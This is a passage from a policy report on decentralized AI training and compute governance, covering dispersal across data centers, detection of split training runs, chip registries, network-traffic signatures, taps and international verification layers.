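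Decentralized training can also spread the model itself. In a DiLoCo run, every participant starts each round with a complete copy, so a government that waits until training ends to restrict the model's release may be too late. Kryś and colleagues also expect post-training, which improves a model after pre-training, to suit dispersed hardware particularly well.

They also see possible benefits in proliferation. Decentralized training could reduce the concentration of power in a few companies and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They recommend assessing how much risk it adds to what is already available. If decentralized models stay far behind the frontier and defenses improve, governments may not need to intervene.

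### How much dispersal hides

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider worries about dispersal overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could therefore track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers who rents large amounts of hardware. The article adds that each data center would still be too big to hide, and that connecting them would take large, visible fiber projects.

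The ownership argument is strong for a firm with several campuses. Low-communication training does not reduce the number of accelerators a frontier run needs, as Kryś and colleagues point out, so the largest owners keep their advantage and export controls on chips remain useful. For a customer renting from several cloud providers, the argument depends on the providers sharing information, which Transformer recommends. The point about fiber is weaker because a company can lease fiber that is already in the ground, and low-communication training works over much slower links.

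Dean Ball was more pessimistic in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047. He argues that if clouds have to check only customers who use a certain amount of computing power at one facility, others can learn from the rule how to avoid the check. He is not very worried about OpenAI or other leading companies doing this. His argument best fits a less prominent customer who rents from several clouds.

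Dispersing the hardware affects rules about a single facility more directly than it affects training thresholds. A developer who splits a run across data centers still has the same duties under the EU AI Act or SB 53, but a government is less likely to notice if the developer fails to report the run.

Ball was unsure whether training would work across data centers with different owners or types of hardware. Covenant-72B has since combined hardware from independent participants, and Decoupled DiLoCo has combined two generations of TPU, both far below frontier scale. His other objection to thresholds, which applies whether or not the hardware is dispersed, is that developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability. He notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months.

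Heim and Pilz are mainly concerned with frontier models, but fixed legal thresholds fall further behind the frontier every year. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the largest internet runs kept growing 20-fold per year, they would reach that threshold about a year after Covenant-72B, and SB 53's 10^26 FLOP threshold about nine months later. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, likewise concludes from simulations that training on dispersed hardware could exceed existing thresholds, at a rising cost.

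Reinforcement learning could also weaken Heim and Pilz's case, as Transformer acknowledges. Sites that only generate answers do not exchange gradients, so developers may depend less on large facilities and fast links between them.

### Detecting compute structuring

Compute structuring resembles splitting a large bank transaction to avoid reporting rules. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication training makes it much more feasible, but they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

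Seferis and Fist argue that clouds could probably detect it. They assume that fewer than ten clouds can host frontier training, and that these clouds verify their customers' identities and report large workloads to one another or to a regulator. They also assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that takes much longer would be out of date.

Their method has two stages:

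1. Each cloud flags workloads that might be training, based on the total computation, the computation per second and the bandwidth between servers. Exceeding any one limit is enough.
2. The clouds or a regulator add up each customer's flagged workloads, including ones that run one after another and ones that run at the same time while exchanging data. If the total is too high, they investigate.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging workloads from 10^24. A thousand H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would reach that in about a month, so this first stage would flag many ordinary business customers. They accept false alarms because missing a dangerous run could be much worse. They also argue that disguising a workload can only add activity, because the training still requires the same computation.

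The method has not been tested on real cloud records. Ansari cites a classifier that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody tried to deceive it, and accuracy falls when a run is split among clouds. Even 95 percent accuracy could produce many false alarms. If 1 percent of workloads were large training runs, and the classifier missed 5 percent of them and flagged 5 percent of everything else, about five out of six alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari have since proposed a way to build classifiers that also recognize disguised training, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a review of papers by the institute's researchers.

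The assumption about fewer than ten clouds holds better for frontier runs than for fixed compute thresholds. Lambda has a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, and even if those GPUs were only as fast as H100s, 10,000 of them would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about a month. Regulators would therefore need reports from smaller clouds as well.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if parts of a model trained almost independently and exchanged hardly any data. They considered this unlikely at frontier scale, partly because the experiments they cite used models with at most 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B was 72 times as large, but its participants still sent updates of about 2 GB each round.

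### Counting by owner and checking customers

The remedies below address different kinds of dispersal, and most need a government to collect information that it does not have today.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Counting by owner | Rules for subsidiaries and partners | One firm, several campuses |
| Customer checks | Verified identities and data sharing among clouds | One customer, several clouds |
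| Chip registry | Serial numbers and records of every transfer | Hidden or scattered hardware |
| Location checks | Software on the chips and trusted servers | Chips exported to other countries |
| Memory threshold | A register of quite small clusters | Many small sites |
| Whistleblower rewards | Legal protection and a place to report | Secret runs that involve many people |
| Inspections | Known addresses and a right of entry | One firm, several campuses |

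A government can count all the accelerators a company owns, wherever they are, without needing to know how the sites connect. The total may include hardware that the company never uses together in a single run, but the extra reporting seems a small burden because there are only about a dozen frontier-scale owners.

An export rule the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 already counts computing power across sites. It restricts the remote use of American chips by companies headquartered in China, Macau and certain other countries. Suppliers need a license for a data center that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An H100 counts for about 15,840 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

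The total includes "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The test therefore depends on shared work, and WilmerHale mentions no minimum link speed. Two unrelated clouds that serve the same customer might count separately. The rule is also meant to limit access to chips, so it would reveal little about training by companies from other countries.

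Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the department previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clearer authority. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

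Identity checks are the most relevant remedy when a customer rents from several clouds. Ansari expects them to be feasible in the near term and sees coordination between clouds as the main difficulty. One proposal Ansari cites would have clouds track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The checks would also have to establish who ultimately owns a customer's business, so that related accounts are counted together.

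The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports could help investigators, but they would not be enough to calculate a customer's total use across several clouds. That would require regular reports in a common format, and agreements between countries if the clouds are in different jurisdictions.

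### Registries and location checks

A chip registry gives every advanced accelerator an identity and records its owners from the factory to disposal. It helps most with scattered or hidden hardware, because it tracks chips rather than buildings. Ansari considers a registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Chips sold before the registry starts are a bigger problem. The draft treaty in the previous section addresses this by having governments locate existing chips and move larger clusters into declared facilities.

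A registry limited to data center accelerators would have covered the B200s in the Covenant-72B run. It would miss runs on consumer GPUs, but adding those GPUs would mean tracking a very large number of private owners. Knowing who has a chip also doesn't reveal what it is being used for.

Location checks can help keep a registry accurate. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds must come from less than 300 km away, or less than about 200 km if it travels through ordinary fiber. The check can often confirm which country the chip is in, but not which building. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

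The Chip Security Act would apply this idea to chips sent abroad. Its options include inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The US chip industry's main association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA had told him privately, but never in writing, that it could meet them.

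By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense package, but it was not yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. NVIDIA had also announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use software that can track its processors' locations. The bill would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The requirement covers exported chips, so it would not help a government find dispersed runs inside the United States.

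### Memory limits, whistleblowers and inspections

MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, added the limit on total memory to its definition of a cluster to make low-communication training at small sites harder. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many sites. Those figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to much larger runs. The limit makes no practical difference to a company whose campuses already exceed every threshold.

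Whistleblower rewards work best when many people know about a violation. A large company has many employees who could report a hidden run, and so could the technicians needed to install and repair equipment in a secret network of small sites. MIRI considers legal protection for whistleblowers easy to introduce because it needs no new technology. Rewards would add little in an open decentralized run, where the activity is already public and the difficulty is finding someone with the power to stop it.

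Inspections can confirm the information in registries and company reports. The draft treaty would allow random visits and visits to suspicious sites, and MIRI hopes that evidence at one location would lead inspectors to others. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version of the bill allows "periodic" audits, which may be announced in advance. Rehman has no legal background, but the practical objection is sound, since an operator with advance notice could move hardware before the visit.

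None of these measures would let a government directly stop a fully decentralized run. Some researchers have proposed building an off-switch into each chip, so that the chip stops working unless an authority regularly renews its license. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for developing such hardware and another four years for deploying it widely enough. Countries that import chips would also have reason to object if a foreign government could disable the hardware.

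## Traffic between sites as evidence of a training run

Two sites that share a training run have to exchange data. Encryption hides the contents, but an observer with access to the link can record how much data crosses it, when, in which direction and between which endpoints. Satellite images and chip registries can show where hardware is, and traffic might show that two sites are working together. How much the traffic reveals depends on the training method and who observes it.

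### The pattern of a run over two sites

The table gives the expected traffic for the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model, trained on about 6,000 H100s at two sites with 10-second steps.

| Method | Sent each way | Average rate each way | Total per day each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 800 GB every 10 seconds | 640 Gb/s | 6,900 TB |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 100 steps | 800 GB every 1,000 seconds | 6.4 Gb/s | 69 TB |
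| DiLoCo with 4-bit values | 200 GB every 1,000 seconds | 1.6 Gb/s | 17 TB |

Synchronous traffic rises and falls with each training step. If the exchange takes up the whole backward pass, the link carries about 960 Gb/s for 6.7 seconds and almost nothing for the next 3.3. Both sites send the same amount, and the pattern repeats day and night for weeks, except during failures. A run on 100,000 GPUs with the same batch size needs about 11 Tb/s, with bursts 0.6 seconds apart.

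An observer can also roughly estimate the size of the model from the size of a burst. At two bytes (16 bits) per gradient, an 800 GB burst corresponds to 400 billion parameters. The estimate fails if the observer doesn't know how much the developer compresses the gradients, since 200 GB could mean 100 billion parameters at 16 bits or 400 billion at 4 bits.

An observer's ability to see the rhythm depends on how often the equipment records traffic. Network operators often keep five-minute averages, in which the synchronous run would appear as a flat line at 640 Gb/s. Ordinary DiLoCo with 4-bit values would be easier to recognize in such records. Over a 100 Gb/s link, it sends for 16 seconds in every 1,000, so one five-minute average would show about 5 Gb/s and the next two or three would show nothing. Streaming DiLoCo spreads its exchanges out and can produce a nearly constant 1.6 Gb/s.

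In reinforcement learning, most of the data flows one way, from the trainer to the sites that generate answers. From the outside, this traffic looks more like a company distributing software than like two sites training a model.

### Ordinary traffic with similar features

Data centers exchange large amounts of data for other reasons, and each kind of traffic shares some features with training.

| Traffic | Direction | Timing | Endpoints |
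|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | Equal both ways | Every few seconds or faster, for weeks | A few fixed sites |
| Low-communication training | Equal both ways | Every several minutes, or constant | A few fixed sites, or many small ones |
| Storage replication | Mostly toward the second copy | Whenever users change data | Fixed sites |
| Backups | One way | Usually at set hours | Fixed sites |
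| User requests | Usually more out than in | Rises and falls with the time of day | Very many |

Direction and timing should distinguish most of this traffic from synchronous training. Direction is less useful when two sites store each other's backups, because data then flows both ways, but there is no reason for backups to repeat every 10 seconds with the same volume.

At the largest companies, the total volume of traffic between sites is weak evidence of a training run. On a 16 Pb/s link like the one in Meta's example, the 640 Gb/s exchange would use 0.004 percent of the capacity, and the 11 Tb/s exchange 0.07 percent. An observer would have to isolate the traffic between AI servers before looking for a pattern.

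Low-communication training is much harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic. Many companies back up 17 TB a day. A developer who trains at a single site may also save copies of the model elsewhere in case of disaster. Copying a 4 TB checkpoint to a second site once an hour takes about 9 Gb/s, more than either DiLoCo example. The backup runs in only one direction, but an observer who sees only totals would probably find it more suspicious than the DiLoCo training.

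Software can recognize some kinds of traffic from the pattern of a connection's first packets. *FastFlow* (2025) reports accuracy on a university network of over 99 percent for video conferencing, 95 percent for mail and 93 percent for software updates. The system processed 22.9 million connections in a week, so even a 1 percent error rate would mean 229,000 wrong labels. Conferencing and mail are also easy to learn because examples are plentiful. A classifier for training across sites would need labeled records of such runs, which only a few companies have.

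### Traces of the link itself

Setting up a long-distance link leaves evidence before any data crosses it, including fiber leases, construction permits, transceiver orders and amplifier buildings along the route. This evidence can show that two sites could work together, but the same link could carry backups and user traffic.

Only very large links would be conspicuous. A run on 100,000 GPUs would need 11 Tb/s, which fits on 14 channels of 800 Gb/s, less than a quarter of what a single pair of fibers can carry. A company that already leases a pair on the right route would need no construction. Epoch AI's 23-site design, with 6 Pb/s between neighboring sites, would need about 117 pairs, which would be easy to notice.

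*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research institute RAND, examines how governments could check compliance with AI rules. It treats supplier records, financial audits and satellite images as supplements to stronger methods, because each covers too little by itself or can clearly be evaded. But a violator who evades one of them may have to involve more people or specialized companies, which creates other chances of discovery.

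### Finding training jobs in flow records

Engineers have already identified training jobs inside a data center without reading the jobs' data. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that has run since October 2024 on a large platform where customers rent GPUs. The platform's operator doesn't know how customers configure their jobs, which makes slowdowns hard to diagnose. But the platform's switches keep flow records, which list the source, destination, start time, size and duration of each transfer.

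The system works in three stages:

1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, since GPUs in different jobs have no reason to communicate. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, so the system also merges groups that use exactly the same set of servers.
2. It looks for pauses between transfers, which mark the boundaries of training steps. Within a step, pipeline transfers between two GPUs all have the same size, while data-parallel transfers vary.
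3. It reconstructs a timeline for each GPU, using the end of the data-parallel traffic as the end of a step.

Jiang and colleagues report that they correctly identified every job and its types of parallelism from one minute of records. Their reconstructed timelines were off by less than 0.3 percent.

Part of the method could also apply to links between sites. Synchronous training across sites has the same regular steps, and a minute of detailed records would cover six steps in the 400-billion-parameter example. An operator with records from both sites could probably match the bursts at each end.

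The system assumes that communicating GPUs belong to a training job, so it doesn't separate training from other traffic. It also needs information from inside the platform, namely the address of each GPU and a map of the servers. On a long link, an outsider may see only the combined, encrypted traffic of thousands of GPUs. With DiLoCo, most one-minute samples would contain no exchange between the sites, and observing ten rounds would take almost three hours. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence of what an operator can learn about its own network, but weak evidence that an outsider could learn the same things.

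### An inspector with the operator's consent

An inspector working with the operator can see the most. The inspector could compare the jobs scheduled at both sites with the usage records that cloud providers already keep. If bursts of traffic between the sites match the training steps at each end, the two sites are almost certainly sharing a run, and the records would show which accelerators took part.

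The inspector could also ask the operator to pause the job, then check whether the traffic stops. If it does, that is convincing evidence that the traffic wasn't backups or replication, though the operator would lose some training time.

All of this relies on complete and accurate records. An operator who wanted to hide a run could leave it out, so an inspector who doesn't trust the operator needs independent measurements.

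### A telecom carrier

How much a carrier can see depends on the service it sells. If it leases out dark fiber, it knows the route and the number of fibers, but the customer's own equipment sends and receives the data. If it sells a channel of fixed capacity, it may be able to count the data entering the channel. Measuring the light would not show how much data is being sent, because the signal runs at a constant rate even when there is nothing to send. A carrier that routes a customer's packets can see each packet's addresses, size and timing.

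A carrier in this last position could recognize a steady, symmetrical exchange between two data centers and identify who pays for the connection. It could not confirm that accelerators produced the traffic, or tell one customer's job from another's if a cloud company combines their traffic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates monitoring of internet traffic as likely ineffective against low-communication training.

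Carriers also tend to have the least visibility into the traffic that would be the strongest evidence of a training run. The companies with the largest synchronous runs own or lease fiber and operate it themselves, while participants in small internet runs often send their traffic through ordinary providers. In the Covenant-72B run, a participant uploaded about 2 GB every 21 minutes, an average of 13 Mb/s, comparable to a high-quality video stream.

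### An outside state

A foreign government without access to the sites has to rely on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own tools for checking compliance from a distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives satellites and radar as examples. The first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union provided only for this kind of verification, which suggests states accept these methods relatively easily.

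*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as methods that work without access to the sites. It does not list network traffic. These methods could locate two large data centers and perhaps reveal their suppliers and new fiber between them, but they could not prove that the two had trained one model together.

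The comparison with arms control is limited because heavy traffic between two data centers has many more innocent explanations than a missile test. Intelligence agencies could try to intercept communications or recruit sources, which Baker and colleagues include among their main methods because it may work without the other side's cooperation. But a government that learned of a violation this way might be unable to share its evidence without revealing how it got it.

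### Network taps

Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that inspectors don't have to rely on the operator's records. The operator and the inspectors would both examine the tap's design, so that each could trust that it does only what it is meant to do.

A tap could sit next to the chip or at the network adapters and switches. Next to the chip, it would capture nearly everything, but it would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary connections, some of them in the same package as the chip. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. At the adapters and switches, speeds are closer to 100 GB/s and the equipment is easier to modify, but the tap would miss traffic inside the server.

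Even at 100 GB/s, a tap that stored everything would fill a 1 TB drive every 10 seconds. The proposed procedure therefore relies on samples:

1. Both sides install taps that show signs of tampering, and check that no data leaves by another route.
2. The taps record random samples of the traffic, including the small programs, called kernels, that tell GPUs what to calculate.
3. On chips that both sides trust, the inspectors run some of these kernels again to confirm that they do what the operator claims.
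4. The inspectors check whether the recorded data fits the declared job and leaves no room for another.

The fourth step is unsolved. Inspectors could predict the declared job's traffic, or try to reconstruct the job from the traffic, but no complete method exists for either. The tap also needs unencrypted data or the decryption key, and providing either may weaken security. The trusted chips would be in a separate cluster, where the inspecting side controls the equipment and the operator controls what information leaves.

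Tapping a link between sites would be an easier start than tapping every accelerator, which could take millions of devices. The 11 Tb/s link has 14 channels. An outsider can barely detect the low-communication run, but it is the simplest to record in full. At 1.6 Gb/s, a 1 TB drive for each direction would last 83 minutes.

Inspectors could then test a declared DiLoCo run by repeating part of it. They would start from the shared model, train on the same text for one round and compare the result with the update the tap recorded. One site's 3,000 GPUs take 1,000 seconds to complete their share of a round, so a trusted cluster of 300 similar GPUs would need just under three hours. Small random differences between chips would prevent an exact match, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

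Taps placed only on the link between the two sites could confirm that a declared training run spans both, but they could not rule out a second, undeclared run inside one of them.

### The other layers of verification

Network taps are one of six "layers" in the scheme. Baker and colleagues use the word for a set of methods that could, if it worked fully, verify compliance without the other five. Each layer has to answer four questions:

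- Did the operator describe its declared computing work accurately?
- Does that work follow the rules?
- Is there undeclared work on known clusters?
- Are there undeclared clusters?

The scheme is meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The chips may be in many locations as long as one entity controls them, so the scheme covers a company with linked campuses.

| Layer | What it requires | Readiness |
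|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Chips that run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Versions exist, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices, a trusted cluster and a way to analyze the data | Analysis unsolved; the strongest version needs new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use, and trusted chips to repeat parts of declared jobs | Several technical problems unsolved |
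| Whistleblower programs | Protection, rewards and regular contact with inspectors | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Staff interviews | Access to employees and an agreed range of questions | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Existing agencies | Already in use; results hard for others to check |

Security features on the chip would give the most direct evidence of a training run over several sites. Each accelerator could sign a record of the code and data it used, and check that the others in the job were doing the same. The records would identify all the participants, wherever they were. But current chips have a poor security history. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies, according to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues. If chips already in use had flaws that software could not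 fix, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Physical sensors avoid this problem because they are separate from the chips. In a synchronous run, power use at the two sites should rise and fall together, and inspectors could compare this pattern with the bursts of traffic on the link. Estimating how much computation took place is harder, because an accelerator may use anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its capacity, and inspectors can't determine the exact share from its power draw.

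The three layers based on people need no new technology. A run across sites probably involves more people than a run at a single site, since engineers at both ends have to operate the link. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists may not include data center staff. Those numbers could fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Extremely decentralized training on consumer devices would defeat the methods that focus on AI chips, but it would involve many people who could report it.

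Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they considered, and concluded that governments could eventually have six working layers. But they expect that it will be possible to circumvent the three technical layers until research advances substantially. Funding has been small so far. A 2024 program for one family of designs that includes network taps provided $4.1 million.

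### Limiting fast links to approved groups of chips

A more forceful approach is to restrict which chips can communicate quickly. RAND has proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip has fast connections only to an approved group of other chips. A buyer could use the group for ordinary work but could not combine many groups into one large training cluster. This hardware limit would reduce the need to detect synchronous runs.

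Each chip would need a secure identity, a way to recognize the other chips in its group, and a speed limit that its owner could not remove. These features depend on the same on-chip security that Baker and colleagues consider unreliable today, and the idea remains a proposal. It would also do little about chips already installed.

Low-communication training is the main technical objection. In the DiLoCo example with 4-bit values, the two halves of the run exchange 1.6 Gb/s, or about 0.5 Mb/s for each GPU. Saving a 4 TB checkpoint outside the group once an hour takes more than five times as much bandwidth. A limit strict enough to prevent the exchange would also interfere with routine backups, while a looser one would stop only training that synchronizes at every step.

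Limits on a site's internet connection would also be hard to implement. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, there are too many broadband customers to audit, and cutting household speeds far below current levels would be politically unacceptable.

Fixed groups would also burden legitimate users. Large clusters break down often, and an operator replacing a failed GPU would need a spare from the same group or a new approval. Fixed groups would make it harder for cloud companies to change how they divide hardware among customers, which they do regularly. The permitted group size would need regular revision as chips get faster.

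Whoever approves the groups could also abuse that authority by refusing a new cluster during a dispute, so importing countries would have the same reason to object to this as to off-switches. Baker and colleagues suggest that mechanisms that enforce rules as well as check them should require several parties to agree before anyone can act. That would make abuse harder, but rival governments would first have to agree on who those parties are.
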